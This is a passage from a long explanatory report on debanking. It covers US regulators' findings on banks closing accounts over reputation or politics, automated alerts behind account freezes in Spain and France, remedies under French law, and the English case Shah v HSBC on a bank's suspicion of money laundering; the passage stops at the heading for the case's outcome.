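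In an earlier, similar case, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau ordered Citibank in November 2023 to pay $25.9 million over its treatment of applicants for store-branded credit cards between 2015 and 2021. The bureau found that employees had singled out people with surnames ending in "-ian" or "-yan", particularly around Glendale, California, because they associated Armenian Americans with fraud. Employees refused some of these applicants and gave them false reasons. Supervisors told staff not to discuss the practice in writing or on recorded lines. Citi blamed a few employees who had been trying to stop a fraud ring.

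Citi's employees were supposed to use judgment in handling applications, and they used it to discriminate. Their supervisors' instructions show why a review of documents, like the OCC's, can miss the worst conduct. WePay's and PNC's employees recorded their reasons, possibly because they saw nothing wrong with them.

### Putting a number on reputation

Some banks had tried to make their judgments about reputation less subjective. They gave customers scores for reputation risk, or environmental and social scores, and used matrices to decide how to respond to negative news. Under such a matrix, a bank might send a customer for senior review if an allegation was serious and the newspaper that published it was prominent. The OCC could not determine that these methods effectively measured the risk to a bank's reputation.

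This is a weaker finding than that the methods failed, but it is hard to see how a bank could have proved that they worked. A lender can test a credit score by checking whether borrowers with low scores default more often. A reputation score has no comparable event to count. If the bank drops a controversial customer and no scandal follows, dropping the customer may have prevented one, or there may have been no danger. A bank could compare controversial customers it kept with similar ones it dropped, and look for lost deposits or higher borrowing costs, but scandals serious enough to cause such losses are rare and usually have several causes.

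The inputs were also broad. The preliminary findings quote one bank's policy that "clients previously or currently subject to negative media and/or controversy" might need heightened review. Business lines at another bank required such a review for customers who had experienced demonstrations, blockades or strikes. A customer could therefore attract extra scrutiny because someone else had protested against it. Tom, the invented customer whose step-brother was in the news, came under suspicion for a similar reason. Scoring such inputs makes the bank treat customers more consistently, but it does not make a newspaper article better evidence about them.

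### Criteria fixed in advance

The OCC's remedy is for banks to judge each customer by objective, risk-based criteria, though Gould accepts that a bank need not serve everyone. The National Law Review advises banks to document customer-specific reasons for adverse decisions, such as credit, legal or operational risk, and to adopt written standards for using negative news and outside ratings. Under such standards, a WePay employee would have had to say which rule the flagged activity broke and how, rather than rely on a vague word such as "controversial", and a manager could have checked the answer.

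The objection is that a criterion can be objective and fixed in advance and still exclude a whole group. One example is the use of surname endings at Citi, where two employees would always agree on the result. According to the OCC's preliminary findings, some banks refused to serve companies that derived more than a set percentage of their revenue from coal, a measurable standard that leaves little room for an employee's opinions. The rule of closing an account after two suspicious activity reports (SARs) is just as clear, and could affect shops that take cash the most.

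The OCC partly anticipates this problem. It wants banks' criteria to measure a real risk, and it warned banks that limited expertise or capacity may not justify a rule that excludes small and medium-sized businesses. It also found that industry restrictions may have hurt smaller firms most, while exceptions preserved profitable relationships. A bank could treat its customers more equally by abolishing the exceptions, but it would then exclude more of them.

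Criteria fixed in advance also conflict somewhat with the "individualized" analysis that the OCC called for in December. Leaving fewer decisions to staff reduces the influence of their politics, but it also limits what they can do for a customer who doesn't fit the rule. A bank could reduce the conflict by fixing the list of acceptable reasons for closing an account and requiring staff to show that one of them applies to the customer. It would still need to compare closures across industries, regions and political groups, since a rule can unintentionally exclude a group. Comparing political groups is awkward because a bank should not be collecting its customers' political views.

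Experience with state laws suggests that banks may continue to disfavor an industry after dropping a formal ban on it. The OCC credits laws such as Florida's with prompting many banks to drop industry bans in 2023 and 2024. The banks replaced the bans with "heightened" risk labels and more thorough checks. This may be a real improvement, since a ban excludes every firm in an industry, while a check allows some to qualify. But the OCC could not rule out that a customer's industry still weighed heavily in the decision.

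### The banks, and the regulators who supervised them

JPMorgan told CBS News that its policies prohibit political and religious discrimination, that WePay's processes "did not meet our expectations", and that it had identified and corrected the problem. Citibank and Wells Fargo referred CBS News to the Bank Policy Institute, the industry group whose survey of alerts appeared earlier. The group said that banks support fair access, and it welcomed supervisors' shift in focus from reputation to material financial risk. According to the National Law Review, all nine banks have adopted or revised fair-access policies and improved how they monitor decisions and handle complaints. But the OCC found that few had acknowledged past debanking decisions or set up comprehensive remedies for the customers affected. WePay's use of the word list ended when WePay disappeared, but this did not restore any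 merchant's account.

Cato mainly criticizes the OCC for largely ignoring the government's own role. Throughout the period under review, supervisors expected banks to manage reputation risk, and examiners could have criticized a bank that ignored a controversy. The OCC acknowledged outside pressure from Congress, shareholders, activists, and state and local officials, but did not list federal bank supervisors. Yet PJ Media quotes a warning in Wells Fargo's review of a prospective firearms client that banks "could face greater supervisory pressure" to move away from the industry. This suggests that fear of supervisors influenced at least one decision. Because the OCC was itself one of those supervisors, it is poorly placed to judge how many other decisions that fear influenced.

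Pressure from supervisors does not explain every restriction, however. Banking Dive, a trade news site, reports that Citi and Bank of America became more cautious about financing gun makers after the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida. Several banks agreed in 2019 to stop financing private prisons. Both changes came during Trump's first term, so pressure from the Biden administration is unlikely to have caused them.

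The government has since changed its own rules. The OCC's *2026 news releases* (2026) date the final rule against regulators' use of reputation risk to 7 April. It took effect on 9 June, according to Spencer Fane's *The Debanking Minefield* (2026). The rule bars the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), another federal bank regulator, from criticising or punishing a bank over reputation risk. It also bars them from encouraging a bank to drop customers for their political or religious views, or solely because their business, though lawful, is politically unpopular. The credit union regulator adopted a similar rule in June.

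These rules bind the regulators, so a bank may still drop a customer to protect its reputation if no other law forbids it. Legal 500 reports that the OCC is considering a further rule that would stop banks from discriminating by political or religious belief. Meanwhile, the OCC can consider a bank's record on debanking when it reviews licence applications or rates the bank's service to local communities. Past closures could therefore count against a bank without any finding that they were illegal.

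### What a bank may tell a customer

The OCC found that closure notices often gave little explanation, so customers could not correct misunderstandings. European customers have also received little explanation, under different laws. American banks commonly cite the secrecy of suspicious activity reports (SARs), but the OCC concluded that secrecy alone did not explain the poor communication. It did not find that any bank had used the Bank Secrecy Act as a pretext. When WePay closed an account over a T-shirt, SAR secrecy seems unlikely to have prevented it from explaining why.

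Five federal agencies had addressed the question six weeks earlier, in the joint statement of 2 September published by FinCEN. Under FinCEN's regulations, the ban on revealing a SAR does not cover "the underlying facts, transactions, and documents" behind it. A bank may therefore discuss the date and amount of a payment and the parties to it. It may ask what the payment was for or where the money came from, and it may tell a customer that it is closing the account because of suspected fraud or other suspicious activity. The agencies accept that a well-informed customer might guess from the facts that the bank has filed a report, but disclosing the facts alone does not count as revealing it.

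Before deciding to close Tom's accounts, XYZ Bank could have asked him about the large payment to his step-brother and the later repayment. It could also have told him afterwards that these payments were the reason. If it had filed a SAR, it could not have told him so.

The distinction works less well for the hair salon that lost its account under a two-SAR rule. The bank may tell the owner that it is concerned about repeated small cash deposits, and she can produce her till records. But it cannot tell her that two reports triggered the closure, because that would reveal the reports. If the rule is automatic, her records will not help unless someone at the bank can make an exception. A bank that wants to give its real reasons would have to base closures on the customer's conduct rather than the number of reports.

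The agencies' statement does not require banks to explain anything. It changes no legal requirement and creates no new supervisory expectation, and it advises banks to take care case by case. A compliance officer who says too much may commit an offence, but sending the stock letter has so far risked little more than a complaint. Many banks may therefore keep sending it unless doing so becomes riskier.

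### The consumer bureau's investigation

The CFPB may make it riskier for banks to stay silent about account closures. On the day the OCC published its report, the bureau announced an investigation into whether the nine banks and others had complied with consumer financial law. Legal 500's *Federal Regulators Announce New Initiative To Investigate Debanking Practices* (2026) reports that the bureau was already reviewing complaints, supervisory information and enforcement data, and that it has updated its complaint portal to invite complaints about debanking.

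The bureau named three areas of law. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which it also used against Citi, forbids discrimination in lending on grounds that include religion and national origin, but not political opinion. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a firm to notify consumers when it turns them down because of a consumer report. The third is the ban on unfair, deceptive or abusive practices, which mainly protects people who use financial services for personal or household purposes. None of these laws is a particularly good fit for a shop that lost its payment processing for selling Trump flags. A religious customer who was refused a loan would have a stronger claim, as would a consumer who received a false explanation.

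In Legal 500's *CFPB Opens Debanking Investigation Into Nine Large National Banks* (2026), the law firm Sheppard summarises an article by A.J. Dhaliwal, who advises banks to check whether the reasons they record for closing accounts match the real ones. A reviewer's note could then matter as much as the decision. If an employee closes an account because of a newspaper story but records "outside risk appetite", the inaccurate record may be a problem for the bank in addition to the closure. The advice could make reviewers more honest, but it could also lead them to write less. If banks tighten their standards, their technology partners may have to change their records too.

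The bureau's capacity is uncertain. Bloomberg Government's *CFPB Opens ‘Debanking’ Probe Even as Employees Remain Sidelined* describes an earlier internal review that required enforcement lawyers to report any past investigation that had turned up relevant documents. The Small Business Administration, a federal agency that backs loans to small firms, went further and ordered about 5,000 lenders to review all their account closures and loan denials for political or religious motives, without saying how far back to look. According to Spencer Fane, it also told them to reinstate customers. Few of the nine banks appear to have offered this on their own.

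## Two customers who could not find out why their accounts were closed

Atilio Andrade, an Ecuadorian in Spain, ran a small business sending people's money abroad from a Valencia neighbourhood. His bank blocked the accounts he used for it and never told him why. He moved to another bank, which froze his accounts almost immediately. After months of questions, he learned that the new bank had mistakenly recorded his money transfers as currency exchange. He fought the banks for two years.

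Imam Koffi Agodjro was working as one of the athletes' chaplains in the Olympic Village in Paris in 2024 when he discovered that his mosque's bank had closed the mosque's account. The bank gave no reason. He learned from the French Interior Ministry that the same thing had happened to others.

Both cases come from a six-month investigation by AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated decisions, and the news agency Agence France-Presse (AFP). They told the story in AlgorithmWatch's podcast *False Positives* (2025), and AlgorithmWatch's *Can Algorithms Close My Bank Account?* gives the main findings. A freeze stops customers from using their money, while a closure ends their relationship with the bank. AlgorithmWatch uses both words for what happened to Andrade, so it is unclear whether his original bank formally closed his accounts.

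### What the reporters could establish

The best-documented mistake is the currency-exchange label. One expert told the reporters that banks consider currency exchange high-risk and the label might have triggered the new bank's screening system, leading to repeated freezes. If so, the software may have worked as designed but relied on false information, and an employee who lifted one freeze without correcting the label would not have prevented the next one.

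But the correct label might not have helped him, because many banks also avoid businesses that send money abroad. The IMF (2017) reported that Republic Bank, one of the largest in the Caribbean, left the money-transfer business and closed the accounts of major providers. In an undated memo, the Inter-American Dialogue, a Washington policy institute, called such closures a persistent issue in the industry. The new bank's labeling mistake also cannot explain why the original bank blocked Andrade's accounts, because the block came first.

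The original bank first denied using artificial intelligence to enforce closures. The reporters then obtained compliance documents showing that it used automated systems to detect unusual and potentially suspicious transactions. When they confronted the bank, it replied that algorithms played a part in its decisions but that a person always had the final say. Both statements could be true, although the change looks evasive. Software that raises alerts does not itself close accounts, and a bank may not think of a set of fixed rules as artificial intelligence.

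AlgorithmWatch concludes that nobody can reliably confirm whether an algorithm caused the closure of either man's account. The podcast's publicity makes a stronger claim, that automated systems had a significant impact "in some instances". The reporters found even less evidence in Agodjro's case than in Andrade's, since they found neither a mistaken label nor an alert.

Other French mosques report similar treatment. According to *French Mosques Allege Discriminatory Bank Account Closures, Seek Government Intervention*, the Rhône Council of Mosques complained that banks had closed the accounts of dozens of mosques and donors without explanation. A word list like WePay's, prejudiced staff or a rule about donations from abroad could each produce such a pattern. Finding out whether banks treat mosques worse would require a comparison with churches and other associations that have similar finances.

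### Does a person review every closure?

In her article for the American Bankers Association, Trew gave the banking industry's position that no bank closes an account "by an algorithm without human review" and that banks typically ask the customer questions first. She was writing about American banks, but Andrade's original bank made much the same claim.

The rule that led to the closure of the hair salon's account after two suspicious activity reports (SARs) seems to contradict Trew, although she could reply that people had reviewed both reports. The dispute is therefore partly about what the person has to review. If human involvement at any stage is enough, the industry's claim is probably right, but it does little to reassure a customer.

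Jacques Sudre, chief compliance officer of the French bank La Banque Postale, told the reporters that between 17,000 and 20,000 people in Paris assess compliance alerts across all banks. With that many reviewers, French banks are unlikely to leave everything to software, but without the number of alerts we can't tell how much attention each one gets. French credit institutions filed 92,038 reports of suspicion in 2023, according to *visant à lutter contre les fermetures abusives de comptes bancaires* (Mattei, 2025), a report for the French National Assembly on a bill against abusive closures. That is roughly five for each reviewer. Either the reviewers spend nearly all their time on alerts that lead to no report, or Sudre's figure includes staff with other duties.

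The original bank's log could explain much of Andrade's case. It should record which rule or score raised an alert, when a person opened the file, what that person read, and who decided to block the accounts. The new bank could also rerun its software with the business labelled correctly. If the alerts disappeared, the wrong label would be a cause of the freezes. If they remained, the bank would have to look for another explanation, such as a general reluctance to serve money-transfer firms.

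A supervisor could test the industry's broader claim by examining the same records for a random sample of closures. It would also need to see cases where software or a standing rule proposed a closure but a person decided to keep the customer. If there were none, the reviewers might be approving every proposed closure.

No one in France appears to know even how many accounts banks close on their own initiative. Mattei asked the Banque de France, the banking supervisor, the finance ministry and consumer groups, and none could give him precise figures. AlgorithmWatch's claim that mistakes like these are "very common" therefore has no more statistical support than Trew's claim that closures are rare. An amendment proposed in the Assemblée nationale asked the government to report the yearly number of closures and the reasons for them.

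### When dropping a probably innocent customer pays

Mariola Marzouk, an industry insider, told AlgorithmWatch that bank investigators "choose to err on the safe side" because they don't want to be held responsible if a customer later turns out to be a money launderer. This can be rational for the bank even when it believes the customer is probably innocent, as a calculation shows.

Let p be the chance that the customer is laundering money, C_wrong the bank's cost of dropping an innocent customer, and C_miss its cost of keeping a launderer. Closing the account has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_wrong, and keeping it has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Closing is therefore cheaper when

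p > C_wrong / (C_wrong + C_miss).

If a miss costs the bank 50 times as much as a wrongful closure, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. Suppose 100 customers each have a 5% chance of being launderers, and each wrongful closure costs the bank 1 unit. If the bank keeps them all, it can expect to keep five launderers, at a cost of 5 × 50 = 250. If it drops them all, it can expect to close the accounts of 95 innocent customers, at a cost of 95. The bank therefore saves 155 by dropping them all.

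The National Consumer Law Center's *Statement for the Record* (2025), which the American advocacy group submitted to a Senate committee, quotes an estimate that can be used in this formula. The Bank Policy Institute concluded that 90 to 95% of the people whom banks report are probably innocent, because the banks it surveyed received so little feedback from law enforcement. The inference is weak, since a lack of feedback does not show that someone is innocent. But even if the estimate is right, the remaining 5 to 10% is well above 2%, and a bank with these costs would save money by dropping every customer it reported.

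The bank could also investigate further before deciding. If an inquiry always revealed the truth, the bank would avoid both mistakes and pay only for the inquiry. This would be cheaper than immediate closure if the inquiry cost less than (1 − p) × C_wrong. If dropping an innocent customer costs the bank $200 in lost business and p is 5%, the limit is $190. A phone call to Tom about the family loan would have cost far less. But a money-transfer business may need repeated checks by experienced staff, which could easily cost more than the bank earns from it.

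TD Bank is the usual example of how much a bank can pay for failing to catch money launderers. In October 2024 it pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed to pay about $3 billion in penalties. According to the US Justice Department, three laundering networks had moved more than $670 million through the bank's accounts. For more than six years, the bank's automated system had left 92% of its transaction volume unmonitored.

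The authorities punished TD for the failure of its whole programme, not for misjudging one doubtful customer, so these penalties do not give a value for C_miss. Closing more of the accounts its software flagged would not have solved the problem, because the software left some payments unchecked. But a manager at another bank may remember the $3 billion and decide that keeping any doubtful customer is too risky.

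Banks have paid much less for wrongful freezes and closures than TD paid in penalties. The National Consumer Law Center cites a 2022 order by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) requiring Wells Fargo to pay $160 million to over one million people. Between 2011 and 2016, the bank had improperly frozen or closed their accounts over suspected fraudulent deposits, relying largely on an automated fraud detection system. The payment came to less than $160 per person, at least six years later.

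Bank of America paid more per account. It froze about 350,000 debit cards carrying unemployment benefits in California after widespread fraud, and many belonged to people who were entitled to the money. A judge barred it from freezing these accounts solely because of an automated fraud filter, and in 2022 regulators fined it $225 million. That is about $640 per frozen card, though some cards belonged to fraudsters and the fine also covered the handling of complaints. Both banks' cases show that large banks have relied mainly on software to cut customers off from their money, but they mainly concern fraud controls, so they do not directly refute Trew's claim about closures.

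The formula counts only the bank's costs. If a wrongful closure also does 20 units of harm to the customer, the total is 21, and the threshold rises from 2% to 21/(21 + 50), or about 30%. But a missed launderer harms other people too. The French supervisor ACPR (2025) describes "rebound accounts", which receive money from victims of scams and quickly pass it on. If that harm adds 150 units to the 50 for a miss, the threshold falls to about 10%. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that a bank can drop too many customers from society's point of view without misjudging its own interests. The bank also gets the full benefit of dropping a launderer who then opens an account at another bank.

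### Who could have corrected the label

Several people may handle the information that leads to a closure, and often no one sees all of it. The table shows a typical arrangement, though banks divide the work differently.

| Who | What they know | What they can correct | To whom they answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | Where a news report or list entry came from | The entry | Client banks and data protection authorities |
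| Software vendor | How the software works | Faults in the software | The bank, under a contract |
| Model team | Thresholds and overall results | Settings and training data | The model's owner and a risk committee |
| Analyst | One customer's file | The result of a review, and sometimes the customer's profile | A team leader |
| Closure committee | A summary of the case and the bank's criteria | The closure decision or the rule behind it | Senior management |
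| Senior compliance officer | Alert and SAR totals, and supervisors' criticisms | Policy and staffing, within a budget | The board and supervisors |

A software vendor does not normally answer to the customer, who has a contract only with the bank. If faulty software leads to a wrongful closure, the bank may have a claim against the vendor. The customer would need some other legal basis to sue the vendor, and would first have to find out which software the bank used.

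Andrade's label could have come from several of these points. An employee may have chosen the wrong category, the form may have had no category for money transfers, or the bank may have bought the classification from a data supplier. If his customers sent euros to Ecuador, which uses the US dollar, each payment involved a currency conversion, so the mistake would be understandable.

Who can properly correct the label depends on where it came from. An analyst who notices the mistake may be able to change one customer's profile, but if the form caused it, the bank will go on mislabelling money-transfer businesses until someone redesigns the form. If the mistake is in a supplier's data, the supplier can correct it and help the customer at every bank that buys the data, whereas an analyst's correction applies at only one bank.

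AlgorithmWatch describes a harder case, in which data brokers collect online accusations against refugees and dissidents, and banks use them to assess customers' risk. A broker may correctly record that a government accused someone of terrorism. An analyst at the bank sees a match for terrorism and may not know that the accuser is an authoritarian state persecuting an opponent. The record is accurate, so the broker may have nothing to correct. Someone at the bank has to decide how much weight to give the accusation, and a senior compliance officer is better placed than an analyst to set a policy for all such cases.

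This division of work makes little difference in law. In France, as in the United States, reporting a suspicion does not oblige a bank to close the account, and Mattei explains that the bank is responsible for that decision. A bank that says the law required a closure may therefore be hiding its own decision.

### Moral crumple zones

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argued that when an automated system fails, the worker nearest to the accident can similarly absorb the blame despite having had little control, which protects the reputation of the system and its makers.

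One of Elish's examples is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room led the operators to think it was closed, because the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Much of the early blame went to the operators. Another example is the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009, which killed 228 people. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots, who had little practice in flying by hand at that height, stalled the aircraft. Elish accepts that the pilots made mistakes, but she objects that public accounts paid too little attention to the automation that had left them poorly prepared.

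Analysts resemble these operators in some ways. They review customers whom software selected, use profiles that somebody else filled in, and often have only a few minutes to decide. But customers can't blame an analyst they have never heard of, and neither Andrade nor Agodjro learned who had reviewed his file, if anyone had. Customers are more likely to be angry with branch staff, like the manager who sympathised with Tom but could do nothing for him. Such a manager fits Elish's description up to a point, since he is close to the customer and has no control over the decision, but he is unlikely to lose his job over the complaints he has to listen to.

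Regulators made the institutions pay in the TD, Wells Fargo, Bank of America and bunq cases, which is also not what Elish's argument would predict. FinCEN did punish an individual in 2020, when it fined Michael LaFontaine, a former chief operational risk officer of U.S. Bank, $450,000. The bank had capped the number of alerts to match its staffing. LaFontaine was a senior executive with some power over that cap, unlike an analyst working through the queue.

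Elish's argument fits better inside the bank, mainly when the mistake is failing to catch a money launderer. The record may identify the analyst who dismissed the alert without showing that a manager set the pace of work or that an agent left out a decisive fact. Amalgamated Bank runs this risk because it holds the investigator accountable for a decision that an agent has prepared. A bank could check whether it treats analysts fairly by comparing how it disciplines those who accepted a wrong recommendation with what happens to the people who built or approved the system. Banks do not normally publish this information, so it is hard to say how often analysts take the blame.

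Andrade's original bank defended its software against the charge of deciding alone by insisting that a person had the final say. But it did not identify that person, and Andrade could not ask what they had considered. Elish worries that the wrong person will be blamed, whereas Andrade could find no one who would answer for the decision.

### Complaints and requests for data

A customer who thinks a closure was wrongful can start by making a complaint, as Trew notes. She also suggests that customers whose lawful transactions look unusual explain their business to the bank in advance. This is sensible advice for a shop that takes a lot of cash, but it would not have helped Andrade much if the bank had already recorded his explanation under the wrong heading.

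Tom's case also showed that complaints staff may have no access to the anti-money-laundering file. A customer may do better to ask which facts the bank has on record than to demand that it reverse the closure. American regulators now tell banks that they may discuss such facts, though banks don't have to. In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to a copy of their personal data, normally within a month, and a right to have mistakes corrected.

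A data request could help someone in Andrade's position because he could make one without knowing whether the bank suspected him of anything. If the data he received listed his business as currency exchange, he could challenge that entry. The bank could still withhold material that would reveal a report to the authorities, and how much it must explain about a score is a separate legal question. Only individuals have this right, so Agodjro could ask for data about himself, but his mosque could not use the GDPR to obtain the file on its account.

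### Ombudsmen and the problem of silence

An ombudsman can ask a bank questions that the bank would not answer for a customer. The ombudsman of the AMF, France's financial markets regulator, describes a woman who objected that her bank had closed her securities account and sold her investments without asking her permission. When the ombudsman contacted the bank, it explained that it had emailed her in March 2022 to ask for updated personal information, which at least made clear what the two sides disagreed about.

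A French customer who loses an ordinary bank account has less help. When Mattei wrote his report, a bank had to give two months' notice but did not have to give reasons. The customer had no grounds for legal action over the closure unless they suspected discrimination. They could not go to the bank's mediator either, because the law set no limits on the bank's freedom to end the contract, so the mediator had no standard to apply.

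The French Senate voted unanimously in October 2024 to make banks explain account closures on request, except where this would harm national security or public order. Mattei objected that the exception would reveal which customers a bank had reported. If a bank closed 100 accounts, 20 of them after reporting the customer, and explained only the other 80 closures, the 20 customers could guess that they had been reported. Bank representatives told him that they would have to disobey such a law or give everyone stock reasons.

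He proposed that the mediator should learn the reason and check that it was legitimate without telling the customer what it was. The customer would have the right to apply during the notice period, which would continue until the mediator decided. Mattei wanted to treat closures as abusive if the bank's only motive was a customer's low profitability or the paperwork that certain customers cause. Under this proposal, a mediator could review a closure even if the bank had not explained it to the customer, but that might not have helped Andrade. A mediator who checked only the type of reason could accept "high-risk business" as legitimate and never discover that the label was wrong. To catch that mistake, the mediator would have to examine the evidence and ask the customer about it.

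The text that the Assemblée nationale adopted would fine a bank at fault up to 0.1% of its turnover and stop it from charging customers for moving their money elsewhere. But in a report for the Senate dated 29 April, *consacrant une garantie à l’accès au compte bancaire*, Canévet (2026) still described banks as free to end account contracts unilaterally.

### The basic account

Customers who cannot find another bank may be able to get a basic account. AlgorithmWatch describes a procedure in which the central bank chooses a bank and forces it to accept the customer. The procedure is French and dates from 1984, although AlgorithmWatch presents it as EU law. The EU's rules on basic accounts cover only consumers, so they would not guarantee an account for Andrade's business. The French procedure also covers companies and associations, which could include Agodjro's mosque.

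AlgorithmWatch also wrongly claims that these accounts offer no debit cards or transfers. The official French list in Canévet includes a payment card, transfers, direct debits, and cash deposits and withdrawals, but not a chequebook or an overdraft. Mattei points out that the card checks the balance for every payment, so it may not work at a petrol station that reserves more money than the customer spends. He considers the account a poor substitute for an ordinary one when the customer is a company or association.

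To qualify for a basic account, a customer whose account has been closed must have no other account in France and must apply to a bank and be refused. Since 2022, fifteen days without an answer has counted as a refusal. The Banque de France then has three working days to choose a bank. Under these rules, a customer who starts promptly can finish well within the two months' notice. But Mattei reports that banks are often reluctant to take these customers, and that some banks have gone to court to argue that another bank was closer.

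About 30,000 people a year now use the procedure, down from 60,000 in 2017. The banking industry sees the fall as a sign that abrupt closures are marginal or becoming rarer. France's public audit office linked it to the difficulty of the procedure. Both could be partly right, but it is impossible to tell from these figures because nobody counts the customers who lose an account and never apply.

According to IEOM's *Le droit au compte*, a guide by the central bank for France's Pacific territories, a bank may close even a basic account if it has reason to suspect that the customer deliberately used it for illegal transactions, or if it cannot complete its checks on the customer. A customer could therefore lose a second account because of the same mistaken suspicion, but this time the bank must normally give its reasons to the customer and the central bank.

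## Shah v HSBC: an English court asks whose suspicion it was

Jayesh Shah, a businessman based in Zimbabwe, and his wife claimed over $300 million from HSBC Private Bank for delaying four payments while it reported its suspicions to the authorities. The bank had refused to explain itself, but four years after he sued, it had to produce the employee who had suspected him. The bank won. Shah had argued, among other things, that a suspicion generated by a computer programme should not count. That question now concerns any bank whose software proposes reports and whose staff confirm them.

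### Four delayed payments

In July 2006 Shah moved about $28 million to HSBC in London from Crédit Agricole in Geneva. He told his account manager, Kalpana Shah (no relation), that someone was trying to get into his Geneva account and that he would soon want to send the money back. In September he asked HSBC to return it, but the bank refused, saying only that it was "complying with its UK statutory obligations". HSBC had sent a suspicious activity report (SAR) to the Serious Organised Crime Agency (SOCA), which then handled such reports, and asked for its consent to the payment. The dates come from the Court of Appeal's judgment in *Shah & Anor v HSBC Private Bank (UK) Ltd* (2010).

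| Shah's instruction | Amount | SAR | Consent | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 September 2006 | $28,807,432.88 | 21 September | 2 October | 3 October |
| 26 September 2006 | $7,282.50 | 28 September | None; Shah cancelled on 29 September | None |
| 6 February 2007 | $8,904,910.65 | 7 February | 14 February | 15 February |
| 28 February 2007 | £457,956.66 | 28 February | 2 March | 5 March |

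According to Shah, the most damage came from the smallest payment, which was for a former employee in Zimbabwe named Kabra. When the money did not arrive, Kabra went to the police and told them that Shah was suspected of money laundering. Zimbabwe's central bank asked Shah what had happened in London, and he could not answer satisfactorily. In April 2007 the central bank seized about $307 million of his investments, which it returned two months later without the interest. *Suspicious minds* (2011), a briefing by the law firm Clifford Chance, notes that investigators found that the transfers were not connected with any crime.

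### A suspicion need not be reasonable

Under the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, a bank commits an offence if it transfers the proceeds of crime while knowing or suspecting what they are. It can protect itself by reporting the suspicion and waiting for consent. When Shah sued, the bank had to make the payment unless the authorities refused consent within seven working days. If they refused, the bank had to wait up to 31 more days, during which the authorities could ask a court to freeze the money.

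The courts took the meaning of "suspect" from a criminal case, *R v Da Silva*. In a case like Shah's, someone at the bank must see "a possibility, which is more than fanciful" that the money comes from crime. Mere unease is not enough, but the suspicion need not be clear or based on reasonable grounds.

Shah's lawyers demanded proof that HSBC had suspected anything. They also argued that any suspicion would have been irrational, mistaken or the result of the bank's own negligence. If a computer programme had generated the suspicion automatically, they argued, no human had held it and the Act did not apply.

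In the High Court's *Shah & Anor v HSBC Private Bank (UK) Ltd* (2009), Mr Justice Hamblen rejected all these arguments. He said that if a suspicion had to be reasonable, a bank could be liable to its customer for doing what the Act compelled it to do. In his view, asking whether the bank had been careless in gathering its facts would impose the same test indirectly. Shah's lawyers gave the example of a bank that suspects one person but reports another through a clerical error. Hamblen replied that in such a case nobody might ever have suspected the second person, but HSBC had made no such mistake.

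The judge was more sympathetic to the argument about computers, which he said "may well be correct" if no human held the suspicion. But he thought this was not such a case, and that such cases were hardly ever likely to arise because people would inevitably take part in the decision to report. The Court of Appeal agreed. It called the position "less clear in theory" but found it almost impossible to imagine a report without human input. HSBC's solicitor had also stated that at least three employees were suspicious of each transaction. Neither court therefore decided whether a suspicion held only by software would count.

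Reasonableness does matter when a bank fails to report. An employee who has reasonable grounds for suspicion and does not report commits a separate offence, even if he never actually suspected the customer, and can be imprisoned for up to five years. But a customer has no claim merely because the bank's reasons for suspecting him were bad.

### Making the bank prove it

Hamblen dismissed the claim over the payments without a trial because Shah did not accuse HSBC of bad faith. The Court of Appeal thought this went too far. A bank that does not carry out a payment instruction has, on the face of it, broken its contract. Suspicion is the bank's defence, so the bank has to prove it. A solicitor's statement that unnamed employees had been suspicious was not enough.

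HSBC relied on *K Ltd v National Westminster Bank*, in which the same court had accepted a solicitor's letter as evidence. But the customer in that case had wanted an order for immediate payment while the bank was still waiting for consent and secrecy was essential. Shah wanted damages, and by the time of a trial there would probably be no investigation left to protect. If one was still under way, the judge could take precautions. Lord Justice Longmore wrote that HSBC's argument would give every bank "carte blanche" to refuse its customers' instructions without any court investigation.

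A second appeal, in 2011, limited what Shah gained from this. As Clifford Chance explained, HSBC did not have to identify the employees who had first raised the suspicion. It only had to call as a witness its nominated officer, the person who receives internal reports and decides which ones to send to the authorities.

### Six days in the witness box

The nominated officer, Michael Wigley, worked for a different company in the HSBC group, and the bank could produce no document appointing him, according to the High Court's *Shah & Anor v HSBC Private Bank (UK) Ltd* (2012). Mr Justice Supperstone still held that Wigley's suspicion was the bank's, because Wigley did the job in practice and made the decisions independently.

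The judgment mentions no alert from monitoring software. The suspicion started with the relationship team, who looked after Shah's account. They reported that the amount seemed abnormal for someone living in Zimbabwe, although it matched the wealth he had declared. The compliance department confirmed the concern and passed it to Wigley, who told the court that seven things had made him suspicious. Most of these reasons came to look weaker over six days of evidence.

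| Wigley's reason | What emerged at the trial |
|---|---|
| Relationship and compliance staff were suspicious | He agreed that this should not influence him unless he knew their reasons, but said it had |
| The money came and went within months, as launderers' money often does | He accepted that this would not be suspicious if someone had verified Shah's explanation |
| Shah's explanation seemed implausible | Kalpana Shah had checked it with Crédit Agricole, which Wigley did not know |
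| It was the largest sum for which he had ever sought consent | He could not recall whether he had looked at the account's history |
| Staff had reported concerns before | He contradicted himself about whether the main earlier report gave grounds for suspicion |
| He did not know where the money came from before Crédit Agricole | He agreed that this was true in most cases |
| Shah had connections with Zimbabwe | He agreed that this was hardly relevant on its own |

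One of Wigley's clerks had drafted the SAR, and Wigley kept no record of his own reasoning. He conceded that he would probably not have suspected money laundering based only on the reasons Shah's lawyer could find in the SAR. Wigley had one manager and three clerks under him. His office received about 10,000 internal reports a year, or roughly 40 per working day, and sent on about 4,500.

Supperstone found Wigley "a patently honest witness" who had considered all seven factors. Since the law does not require the reasons to be good, this was enough to establish the suspicion about the $28 million.

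The original suspicion also affected the other three payments. Wigley thought the $7,282.50 for Kabra was coming out of the same account, and he regarded the whole account as tainted. Shah's lawyers said the money was due to come from a separate deposit that nobody had suspected. The judge doubted this but held that it would make no difference, because Wigley could be wrong about the account and still be genuinely suspicious. The last two payments were not suspicious in themselves, and Wigley said the bank delayed them only because of the first two SARs.

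### Why the bank won

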